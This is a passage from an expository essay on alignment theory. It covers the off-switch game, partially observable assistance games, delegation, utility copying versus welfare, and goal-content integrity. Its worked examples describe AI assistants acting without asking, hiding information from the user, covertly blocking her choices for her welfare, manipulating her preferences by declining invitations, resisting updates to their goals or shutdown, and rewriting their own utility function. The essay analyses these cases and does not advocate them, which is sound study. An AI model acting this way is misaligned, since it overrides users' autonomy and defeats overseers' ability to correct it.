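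where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. If she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

If Maya makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the assistant should wait only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the assistant is certain that the holiday is worth 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − e), and any chance of a mistake is a reason to book without asking. An assistant that knows exactly what Maya wants and every other relevant fact therefore gains nothing by leaving the off switch alone. This can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But they also note that a robot that knows the human's utility function may lack some fact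 that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

They derive a more exact condition for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The robot should wait if

σ²·E[π′(U)] > |μ|·P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

where π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human both favour waiting.

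A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, though. In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when it had more actions to choose from. Waiting must also reduce the payoff little or not at all. In the holiday example, the assistant would stop asking a perfectly rational Maya if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

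Later work has changed the model of the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any distribution of beliefs and irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the 2017 model treats an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its robot never learns her preferences. It proposes a signalling game in which the human sends messages about her preferences. When her rationality is limited, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function.

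### When the assistant knows more

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In a version of its main example, Maya wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

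| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, Maya learns nothing from its question about which kind it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Maya can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The payoffs in the four cases are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies achieves as high an average. So an assistant with the same payoff as Maya acts without her permission half the time, even though she never makes a mistake. In one case in four, it runs code that she would have stopped if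 she had known what it was.

Full communication removes the need for this. If the assistant can tell Maya which code it has, she decides every case correctly, the average payoff rises to 2, and the assistant can always defer. If she tells the assistant her version instead, the average also rises to 2, but the assistant can then decide every case alone, so this doesn't keep her in charge.

A channel that carries only some of the assistant's information can even reduce deference. For any number of messages the assistant can send, there is a game in which one more message turns an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. Giving the human better information can also reduce deference. In a version of the file example with three operating systems, the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the assistant always asks. When she sees the whole number,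 the best expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one kind of code without asking. With more information, the pair can tell apart cases that used to look the same, and their best plan may involve fewer questions.

Information can reduce deference even if Maya ignores why the assistant asks a question. Giving her more information may then lower the payoff too.

### Hiding information from someone with the same goals

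An assistant that shares Maya's payoff can also have reasons to hide information from her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person must install one of several versions of a software package. She can see which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. The shared payoff is 1 if she installs a working version and 0 otherwise. If four versions are available and only one works, she picks it 25% of the time when she sees the full list and every time when the assistant hides the other three.

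Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception. If she knows that the assistant hides exactly the versions that won't work, she learns something from the shorter list. If she doesn't know, she may wrongly conclude that the missing versions aren't available.

The assistant wouldn't need to hide anything if it could show her the full list and say which version to choose. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with an unlimited channel to the human never needs to hide things to share what it knows. They still expect the problem to matter in practice, because messages take time and effort and the assistant and the human may misunderstand each other.

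The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, she strongly prefers one type of computer to another but only weakly prefers one brand. If both machines on offer are of the same type, her choice reveals only her brand preference. The assistant could make one machine look like the other type, see which she picks and use what it learns in later decisions. If they can send each other messages, the assistant doesn't need to do this, because she can tell it her preference.

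Communication doesn't help when the problem is how the person decides. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She could learn which is right and how much it is worth from a long manual, or only which is right from a summary. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the right setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average payoff of about 3.86. With the summary, she expects the right setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.93. The assistant should therefore hide the manual, even though neither of them has private information to pass on.

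Judged by the shared payoff, none of this is a failure, since that payoff is higher when the assistant hides the manual or runs legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff function may not capture all of Maya's preferences. She also can't be sure that the assistant has her utility function, and the off switch and the full list would help her notice if it didn't. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes an assistant that puts keeping the off switch available and telling the truth ahead of its task. According to the paper's analysis, giving the human more information would then no longer make the assistant less willing to wait. But that assistant no longer has Maya's utility function unless she also ranks those things above everything else.

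## Could a principal do better with an agent whose utility function differs?

Maya wants the assistant that serves her best, and that need not be the one that shares her utility function. If an assistant works alone, believes what she would believe and always finds its best option, no other utility function can serve her better than her own. That changes if the available agents differ in more than their preferences, or if other people react to the kind of agent she has. (It also changes for agents with limits, as with the simulated bird that did better with a reward for novelty.)

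### The ally principle

In political science, the ally principle is the rule that a principal should delegate to the agent whose preferences are closest to its own. A legislature, for example, would give a policy area to the agency that most closely shares its views. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, explains that the standard models support the rule when agents are alike in every other respect. Jo also reports that Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that the rule holds for fully informed agents but not when agents lack information or differ in ability.

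Suppose Maya wants to reach the church at exactly noon, and every minute early or late is equally bad. Trains leave every few minutes, but today they are equally likely to all run on time or all run an hour late. One assistant shares her preferences but doesn't know whether the trains will be late, so at best it gets her there 30 minutes off on average. Another assistant knows whether they will be late but would rather she arrived ten minutes early, so it gets her there at 11:50. Maya should choose the informed assistant unless its preferred arrival time is more than half an hour from hers.

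The mismatch still leaves Maya worse off in this example, because she would like the informed assistant even better if it aimed for noon. In Jo's own model, a mismatch between a legislature and the boss of an agency can help the legislature. The boss has a subordinate who proposes a policy, and the boss can accept it or replace it at some loss. Suppose the policies lie on a line, with the legislature's favourite at 0 and the subordinate's at 3. Each party loses 1 for every unit of distance between the policy and its favourite, and the boss loses another 2 by replacing the proposal. If the boss also wants 0, the subordinate proposes 2, the closest policy to 3 that the boss will accept. If the boss wants −2, it will accept nothing above 0, so the subordinate proposes 0 and the legislature gets exactly what it wants.

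An agency like this may not have a utility function to match, because its choices can form a cycle. If the boss prefers 0, the agency picks 3 over 1.5 and 1.5 over 0, because in each case the boss would gain too little to justify overruling the subordinate. But it picks 0 over 3, because the boss would then gain enough to overrule.

A closer match can also fail to help when there is only one agent. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) study a principal who decides which actions to permit. They find that when the world has finitely many possible states and the agent's bias is intermediate, a slightly less biased agent is not always a better choice. Evidence from real legislatures is indirect because researchers lack a good measure of what agencies want. Most have instead checked whether lawmakers delegate more when one party controls the government,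 and Jo describes their results as mixed.

### Delegating every decision, or only some

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who is unsure how accurate an agent's beliefs are, how close its utilities are to hers, and what options it has (its "reach"). The degree of agreement she needs depends on how much she delegates to the agent.

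Suppose Maya is considering letting an assistant make every decision for her, whatever the options turn out to be. If it has her utility function, letting it decide is rational exactly when she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the assistant expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects it to be at least t.

By Theorem 3.4, it is rational for Maya to delegate every decision to an assistant whose utilities may differ from hers if and only if the following condition holds for every combination of beliefs and utilities she thinks it might have. If she learned that the assistant had exactly those beliefs and utilities, and revised her own beliefs accordingly, then whenever she preferred one act to another, the assistant would prefer it too. It follows that if the assistant thinks one event more likely than another, she must think it at least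 as likely as the other.

The proof constructs a decision that exposes any disagreement. Suppose Maya would want the early train if she learned that the assistant had a certain set of beliefs and utilities, but an assistant with that set would want the late one. She might then face a choice between two plans. If the assistant has those beliefs and utilities, one plan puts her on the early train and the other puts her on the late train. Otherwise, both plans put her on the same bus. Delegating this choice can only make her worse off. The argument requires that the available acts include such combinations, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities and might break ties either way.

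The condition resembles the repaired version of Worley's one-way condition, with beliefs added. How much it requires depends on what the assistant knows, although Herrmann and colleagues describe it as requiring near-perfect alignment. The assistant in the hotel example ranked the rooms as Maya did but held out for a sea view at odds she would have refused. If it always knew whether a sea view would become available, it would hold out only when that was going to work, as she would want. An assistant that knows everything relevant therefore only needs to rank the outcomes as she does, and the strength of its preferences matters only when it is unsure what will happen.

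A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can accept more disagreement with her agent. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone will offer the principal a bet that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent shares her utilities and puts the chance at either 60% or 40%. She considers it far too cautious, so she would be certain of rain if she learned that its estimate was 60%, and certain of a dry day if it was 40%.

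| Price of the bet | Her expected gain if she decides | Her expected gain if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse for her, and it is better at prices between 0.40 and 0.60, but she and the agent don't agree in the way the theorem requires. At a price of 0.90, an agent with an estimate of 60% refuses the bet, while she would accept it if she knew the estimate. Delegating still leaves her no worse off, because she would also refuse without the estimate. The theorem's condition isn't necessary here because the only decisions are simple bets on rain. If she could ask for the estimate and place the bet herself, she would do even better, with an expected gain of 0.05 at that price.

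The agent in the rain example differs from its principal only in its beliefs. The argument for tolerating different values relies more on the agent having options that the principal lacks. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and utilities and can open boxes that contain gains or losses. Alice faces one of three boxes at random. Only one has a positive expected value, which is 2, so she makes about 0.67 per box on average. Bob faces one of five, the same three plus two with expected values of 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.90. Alice could therefore let Bob make the decisions and pay him a fee of up to 1.23 per box, even though he would prefer a higher fee and she a lower one.

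Herrmann and colleagues put Bob's advantage at 1.46 because their score counts a missed win both as a loss and as a forgone gain. This can mislead, since a fee of 1.30 would be acceptable by that score but would leave Alice with 0.60 per box, less than she makes alone. The point about reach still holds after this correction. If even Bob's worst option were better for Alice than her own best one, she would gain by delegating to him even if he were trying to hurt her. But wider reach can also give an agent much worse options, which makes a mismatch more dangerous. Alice could find out by trial and error how well Bob does, though Herrmann and colleagues note that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise.

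### A manager who wants to sell too much

In strategic delegation, a principal hires an agent because of the mismatch between their goals. An owner gives a manager goals that differ from her own in order to change what a competitor does. The economist John Vickers analysed the idea in 1985, as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987. The mismatch is meant to help the owner, whereas neither Bob's fee nor the informed assistant's preference for arriving early is itself an advantage to the principal.

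Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price is

12 − q₁ − q₂

Each firm has an owner who cares only about profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. If both managers also maximise profit, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each firm earns 16.

Now one owner tells her manager to maximise profit plus 3 for every unit sold, and the other manager can see this. (Assume the managers' pay is too small to affect profits.) The manager with the bonus is keener to produce, so the other manager cuts back to keep the price from falling too far. They produce 6 and 3 units, and the price is 3. The owner who distorted her manager's objective earns 18, and the other owner earns 9.

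The owner could not get the same result by running the firm herself and announcing that she would produce 6 units. If the rival produced only 3, she would do best to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. The rival would foresee this and not cut back so far. Her manager's threat to produce 6 is credible because the manager wants to produce that much.

But the other owner can do the same. If one owner offers a bonus of b per unit, the other's most profitable bonus is 3 − b/4. When both follow this rule, each offers a bonus of 2.4 per unit.

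| Bonus at firm 1 | Bonus at firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.24 | 17.92 |

Both owners would be better off if both had faithful managers, but neither gains by going back to one alone. An owner who did so would earn 10.24 instead of 11.52. (Customers benefit from the contest, since the price falls from 4 to 2.4.)

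The advantage also depends on the bonus being visible. If only one firm offers a bonus of 3 and the rival manager doesn't know about it, the rival still produces 4. The manager with the bonus produces 5.5, the price falls to 2.5, and the owner earns 13.75, less than the 16 she would have earned with a faithful manager. The owner must also be unable to withdraw the bonus secretly. If she used an AI instead of a manager, she would have to convince her competitors of its objective, which they would find as hard to confirm as Maya does.

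### Faithful agents with poor results

The two owners chose their managers with each other in mind, whereas Sourbut and colleagues take the agents as given and ask how well their principals do. In what they call a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and a separate payoff for each principal.

In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a road along the beach, worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the beach road, each loses 2. Suppose the passengers have the same utilities as their cars. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars instead took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4.

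Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss from such failures can be almost as large as the game allows, even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and always gives its best response to the others. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Each aligned agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and the principals get 1 each instead of 99.

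The two principals can also do badly when they want nearly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues use the traveller's dilemma to show that the loss can approach its maximum even as the players' preferences become almost identical. Suppose two agents each name an amount between $1.50 and $99.50, in steps of a dollar. Both receive the lower amount, but whoever named it gets an extra $1.50 and the other loses $1.50. If they name the same amount, each gets that amount. The agents' payoffs never differ by more than $3. But if both name $99.50, either can get $100 by going a dollar lower. The same reasoning applies at every amount above $1.50, so the only equilibrium is for both to name $1.50.

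Sourbut and colleagues measure agents' ability to cooperate separately from their individual capabilities. In random games with about ten outcomes, the principals' average welfare rose with individual alignment, individual capability, the similarity of the agents' preferences and their ability to cooperate. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

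Aligned agents that cooperate perfectly can still serve one of their principals poorly. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to Maya and 0 to her friend Tom, and another is worth 0 to her and 5 to him. Their assistants pick the plan with the higher total utility. If Maya's assistant multiplies her utilities by ten, the totals are 10 and 5, so the assistants choose Maya's plan. Both are still aligned under the strict definition, but the multiplier determines whose wishes count for more. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully cooperative, aligned agents always reach a result that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. Such agents are guaranteed to reach the highest total for the principals only if they all use the same multiplier.

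In the prisoner's dilemma, a mismatch could help both principals. Suppose each appoints an agent that shares her utilities, except that it values defecting against a cooperative partner at 50 instead of 100. Such an agent prefers to cooperate whenever it thinks the other agent is more than 2% likely to cooperate. If two of these agents recognise each other and expect cooperation, each principal gets 99. If one of them recognises that it is facing a faithful agent, it expects defection and defects too, so its principal loses nothing by having appointed it. But if it mistakes a faithful agent for one of its own kind, it cooperates and its principal gets 0.

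## Should an AI copy a person's utility function or aim at the person's welfare?

The strict definition requires an assistant to have the same utility function as Maya, but it is unclear what this means when her preferences are about herself. If there is one cup of coffee left and Maya wants to drink it, an assistant with the same utility function could want her to have the coffee or want it for itself.

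Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learned people's wants by watching them in the morning might want coffee for itself. Their assistance game avoids this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human.

The assistant can therefore make a literal copy of Maya's function, which applies to the assistant's own situation, or a corrected copy, which still applies to Maya's.

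| Who gets the coffee | Maya | Literal copy | Corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The assistant | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine has no use for coffee, but it could use money or electricity. If Maya wants above all to stay alive, an AI that literally copies her utility function will aim above all to keep itself running, so it will have a reason to stop her from switching it off.

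### Wants about oneself

In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that some wants are not wants for the world to be a certain way. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is or much cares, and both are pleased with the world as it is. If one of them began to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but he would not want the world to be any different.

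Lewis concluded that every want is a want to have some property, such as drinking coffee or living on the tallest mountain. Wants about the world are a special case. For example, someone who wants people to settle on five planets one day wants the property of living in a world where they do.

Lewis also expressed this idea using centred worlds, which he took from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In Lewis's version, a centred world is a possible world with one of its inhabitants marked. Quine's example was a cat that wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog. A world might contain two similar cats, one on the roof and one in the dog's jaws. The cat wants to be the first and fears being the second, so it can't simply like or dislike that world.

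According to Lewis, decision theory hardly has to change. An agent's probabilities and utilities just apply to centred worlds instead of worlds. Write U_P(w, i) for the utility that Maya's function gives to being individual i in world w. In the coffee example, this is 10 if i drinks the coffee and 0 otherwise. The strict definition needs the corrected copy:

U_A(w, assistant) = a·U_P(w, Maya) + b

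for every world w, with a above zero. The original formula, U_A = a·U_P + b for every outcome, has this meaning only if the outcomes are worlds. If they are centred worlds, it describes the literal copy, which competes with Maya for the cup.

Each assistant shares Maya's want, but in a different sense. Lewis discusses an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a madman called Heimson thinks that he is David Hume. Heimson believes what Hume believed, since each thinks "I am Hume". If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist, they also share a belief, because both think that Heimson is Hume. The literal copy shares Maya's want in the way Heimson shares Hume's belief, and the corrected copy shares it in the way the psychiatrist shares Heimson's. Lewis adds that Heimson's head could match Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes. By the same reasoning, a machine that reproduced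 the state of Maya's brain would want the coffee for itself.

The corrected copy has to specify which person is Maya, and a long description may not be enough. Another of Perry's characters, an amnesiac called Lingens who is lost in a library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the library but still doesn't know who or where he is. An assistant could have Maya's whole life story without being able to identify her as the person now speaking to it. A developer could refer to her as "the owner of this phone" instead, but if she gave the phone to Tom, the assistant would then aim for Tom to have the coffee.

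### Why copies of a selfish agent conflict

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* is about how a selfish agent could work at all. A comment on the post describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the 2 units for the other copy, because if she expects to be either copy with equal probability, that option is worth 1 unit to her on average and the other is worth 0.5. After the copying, the chooser takes the 1 unit for itself. Its tastes are unchanged, but "me" now refers to only one of the two copies. The egoist therefore has a reason to turn herself into another kind of agent before she is copied.

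The same conflict would arise between two identical assistants with literal copies of Maya's function. If only one of them could use a charging point, each would want it for itself. They would score 0 for that choice on the alignment scale used by Sourbut and colleagues, although their functions over centred worlds are identical. Two assistants with corrected copies would agree that Maya should have her coffee.

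Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on what it perceives.
- It has a fixed utility function over the world, which contains a detailed description of the agent from the start.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Dai argues that agents of the first and third kinds would want to change their own design. The second kind is stable, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. One commenter points out that a stable agent could care about a particular individual other than itself. The corrected copy is an agent of this kind, so the correction removes both the instability and the rivalry.

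If Maya is an agent of the third kind, deciding which of her values the assistant should copy is harder. An AI of that kind would freeze its present values, but Maya might regard the narrowing of her concern as a mistake and try to undo it. If she returned to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. An assistant that matched her present values would put her first, while one that matched the earlier values would care about everyone. Dai leaves the choice open, and methods for idealising her preferences could also disagree about it.

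### A gift that leaves the giver worse off

Suppose the assistant has a corrected copy of Maya's present values. Her brother wants to train as a nurse, and she wants to pay for the course with her savings. She knows that paying will give her several hard years and that her pleasure at his success won't make up for them. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her.

| | Maya's utility | Maya's welfare |
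|---|---|---|
| Gives her savings away | 10 | 3 |
| Keeps them | 6 | 8 |

An assistant with the corrected copy makes the transfer. An assistant that aims at Maya's welfare would rather she kept the money.

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out this gap in *Rational Fools* (1977). He complained that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe what she does. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

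In *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Peter and Schmid (2005) explain that Sen distinguished the motives of self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Maya acts from sympathy if she pays because her brother's worries make her miserable, and the gift may then improve her own life. She acts from commitment if she pays because she thinks she ought to, even though keeping the money would be better for her.

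Commitment may be harder to fit into a utility function. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes acting from commitment as choosing an outcome that one doesn't subjectively prefer. The abstract of Sen's later paper *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* adds that a person can follow rules that go beyond pursuing her own goals, even when those goals include concern for others.

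For example, Maya might politely leave the last cup of coffee but take one if there were two. An assistant that concluded from the first choice that she didn't want coffee would be wrong. A utility function can represent both choices if the outcomes include who took the last cup. The assistant would still have to find out whether she minds drinking the last cup or only minds taking it. If she only minds taking it, the assistant could pour it for her.

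*Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Overvold 1980) argues that equating welfare with preference also makes self-sacrifice impossible. Overvold rejects the view that a person's self-interest is whatever she most wants when she is fully informed. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, and the person has to know that another act would be better for her. But if Maya makes the gift voluntarily and knows all the facts, the gift is what she most wants. On the view Overvold rejects, it is therefore best for her, so she has sacrificed nothing.

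Overvold's own solution was to count only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. Maya's wish to attend a wedding counts towards her self-interest, but her wish that her brother become a nurse does not. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, objects that this leaves out too much. If somebody badly wants her team to win and it does, things have gone well for her in at least that respect.

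Heathwood thinks that a theory of welfare can count every desire and still allow self-sacrifice. On his view, how good a possible life is for Maya depends on how many of the desires she would have during it are satisfied and how many are frustrated, weighted by strength, and not on which life she prefers now. She can prefer the life in which she gives her savings away even though the other life has a better balance of satisfied to frustrated desires. So even if welfare consists entirely in getting what one wants, Maya's present utility function doesn't measure it.

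In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the philosopher Stephen Darwall defines a person's welfare as what somebody who cares about her should want for her, for her own sake. This seems to describe what an assistant should want for Maya, but wanting something for her sake doesn't settle what one may do about it. A friend who cared about Maya might wish that she would keep her savings and still help her with the transfer, because he thought the decision was hers.

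### Her aims or her welfare

An assistant that aims at Maya's welfare is aligned under the strict definition only if her welfare is a positive affine transformation of her utility, which would mean she wanted only her own good. Most people want other things too. Schmidtz writes in *Reasons for Altruism* that other people's welfare enters through our preference functions, and that the desire to help them is often among our strongest.

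The best argument for matching preferences is that an assistant that aims only at Maya's welfare would act more selfishly on her behalf than she would herself. It would give weight to her brother's interests only as far as they affect her welfare, so it might press him to pay back an old loan or discourage him from asking for help.

The case for aiming at welfare is that, as Schmidtz notes, many people want things that are not in their interest. But better information is enough to correct some mistaken wants. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants to go cycling and doesn't know that it will rain. If Maya hates getting wet, an assistant with her utility function and a weather forecast will prefer that she stay at home.

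Aiming at Maya's welfare gives her extra protection only when her ranking would stay the same once she knew the facts. Suppose she would rather win a feud with a former colleague than sleep well for a year. An assistant with her utility function would help her win, while one that aims at her welfare would try to end the feud and might override her choices for her own good, which is called paternalism.

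The off-switch game shows how an assistant that aims at welfare could act this way. A robot with the same payoff as Maya gained by waiting for her permission, because she would stop any action that was bad by their shared standard. But if an assistant that aims at her welfare proposes to block the transfer to her brother, she will refuse, and her welfare will be 3 instead of 8. If the assistant knows these numbers, it would do better by its own standard to block the transfer without telling her.

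Matching Maya's preferences doesn't rule out paternalism either. An assistant that knew rain was coming could lock up her bicycle instead of telling her the forecast. If she cares about making her own decisions, a correct copy of her utility function includes that, and the assistant will usually prefer to tell her. It could still interfere when the stakes were high enough, because her own ranking of the outcomes would then favor interference. An assistant that aims at her welfare also has reason to respect her choices if being in charge of her own life is part of her welfare.

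A developer might try to combine the two aims by averaging utility and welfare. With the numbers above, the gift scores 6.5 and keeping the money scores 7, so the assistant keeps the money. If the developer doubles Maya's utilities, the scores become 11.5 and 10, and the assistant makes the gift. Doubling her utilities doesn't change her preferences, so her preferences can't determine which average to use, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give her wishes relative to her welfare.

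Aiming at welfare also requires a theory of welfare. If Maya obeys the axioms, her preferences between lotteries determine her utility function, but we can't tell from them whether achievement is good for her apart from the pleasure it brings. Overvold thought it probably was, but a hedonist would disagree. A developer who chose the wrong theory could build an assistant that overrode Maya's wishes without making her life better. This risk makes a person's own preferences the safer aim when she is an adult who understands her options. The argument is much weaker for a small child, or for somebody with an addiction who wishes she didn't want the drug.

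### When the principal cares about the assistant

Maya may also want the assistant to get what it wants. Suppose her utility is x from everything else she cares about, plus a fraction k of the assistant's utility:

U_P = x + k·U_A

If the assistant copies her function exactly, U_A equals U_P, so each function is defined in terms of the other. Take x = 10 and k = 0.5. If we start by guessing that U_A is 0, then U_P is 10. Using 10 for U_A makes U_P 15, using 15 makes it 17.5, and the numbers approach 20. In general, the solution is

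U_P = x/(1 − k)

For any k from 0 up to 1, this is a positive multiple of x, so Maya and the assistant rank all outcomes as they would if she didn't care about the assistant. The assistant gains nothing from her concern because it has no preferences apart from hers.

If k is 1, the equation has no solution unless x is 0. If k is above 1, the solution is a negative multiple of x, so both of them would prefer less of everything else she values.

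The strict definition has another difficulty, because it doesn't fix the scale of the assistant's utility function. If U_A is a·U_P, the solution becomes x/(1 − k·a). With k at 0.5, it is 2x when a is 1 and −2x when a is 3. Multiplying the assistant's utilities by 3 is supposed to make no difference, but here it reverses what both the person and the assistant want.

A discussion under Dai's post suggests one way to avoid the circle. One commenter claims that a person can include only an estimate of someone else's utility function in her own, not the function itself. Another replies that she can include a pointer to it, and that the difference appears when she discovers that her estimate was wrong. The circle arises only with a pointer. If Maya cares about a fixed estimate, such as "the assistant wants to avoid deletion", her function no longer refers to the assistant's, and the assistant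 can copy it. But the estimate may be false, and the assistant may want to avoid deletion only because it has copied her concern.

She could also care about the assistant's welfare instead of its preferences. If the assistant can suffer, her utility function can include its suffering like any other fact about the world. A corrected copy would then protect itself as much as she wanted it to. The circularity returns if the assistant's welfare consists in getting what it wants, because her utility function defines what it wants.

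Maya might also want the assistant to have goals of its own. An assistant that exactly matched her utility function could not satisfy that wish, and because it would share the wish, it would prefer to have been built differently.

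## What happens to a match when the person's preferences change?

Today Maya values a city home at 10 and a country home at 4. Weekends at a friend's farm will change her mind, and next year she will value the city home at 3 and the country home at 9. If the developer copies her utility function into the assistant today and never updates it, the assistant is a frozen copy.

If the assistant does nothing, Maya's preferences will change and she will move to the country, which gives the assistant a utility of 4. It could prevent the change by quietly declining her friend's invitations, which would lower its utility by 1. She would then stay in the city, and the assistant would get 10 − 1 = 9, so it declines the invitations.

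The formula U_A = a·U_P + b has no term for time. If Maya's preferences change next year, the match fails, even though the assistant hasn't changed. If the assistant prevents her preferences from changing, the match lasts. An assistant that successfully interferes with her preferences therefore counts as aligned for longer than one that leaves them alone.

These numbers may leave out some of Maya's wishes. She may not want to be stuck in a home she would otherwise have outgrown, or to have an assistant managing her friendships, and a correct copy would include those wishes. But people want to protect some of their present preferences. Someone who has just quit smoking may welcome an assistant that keeps her from wanting cigarettes again.

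### Why an agent would keep its goals

An assistant with a frozen copy of a person's utility function also has a reason to protect that copy from changes. Suppose Maya's preferences have changed and she tries to give the assistant her new ones. After the update, it would help her find a country home, which scores 4 on its current function. If it can block the update and keep her in the city, the outcome scores up to 10.

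Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to behave in certain ways unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Protecting their goals is one of these tendencies. In an example from *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the tendency goal-content integrity. The argument has four steps:

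1. The agent has a final goal, one that it pursues for its own sake, and the goal concerns the future.
2. What the agent does in the future will depend on the goals it has then.
3. If it still has its present goal, it is more likely to act in ways that achieve it.
4. So its present goal gives it a reason to prevent changes to that goal.

The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. Others may trust it more if they can see that it has adopted the goal of keeping its promises. It may want to satisfy others' preferences about its goals. It may want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Or part of its utility function may take more resources to store than its likely usefulness justifies.

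People often seem content to let their values drift. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children now but decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake. She may want to become a person who cares in that way, in which case the change serves a goal she already has. The same could be true of Maya and the country.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses both an action in the world and its own utility function for the next step. Here hₖ is everything that has happened up to step k, and uₖ is the agent's utility function at that step. The paper compares three kinds of agent.

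A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have afterwards, so it maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

Utilities run from 0 to 1. The agent can give itself a function that assigns 1 to everything, which raises the discounted sum to its maximum of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that does this through a bug in its text interface, after which playing well can no longer increase its utility.

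A realistic agent judges the whole future by its present function:

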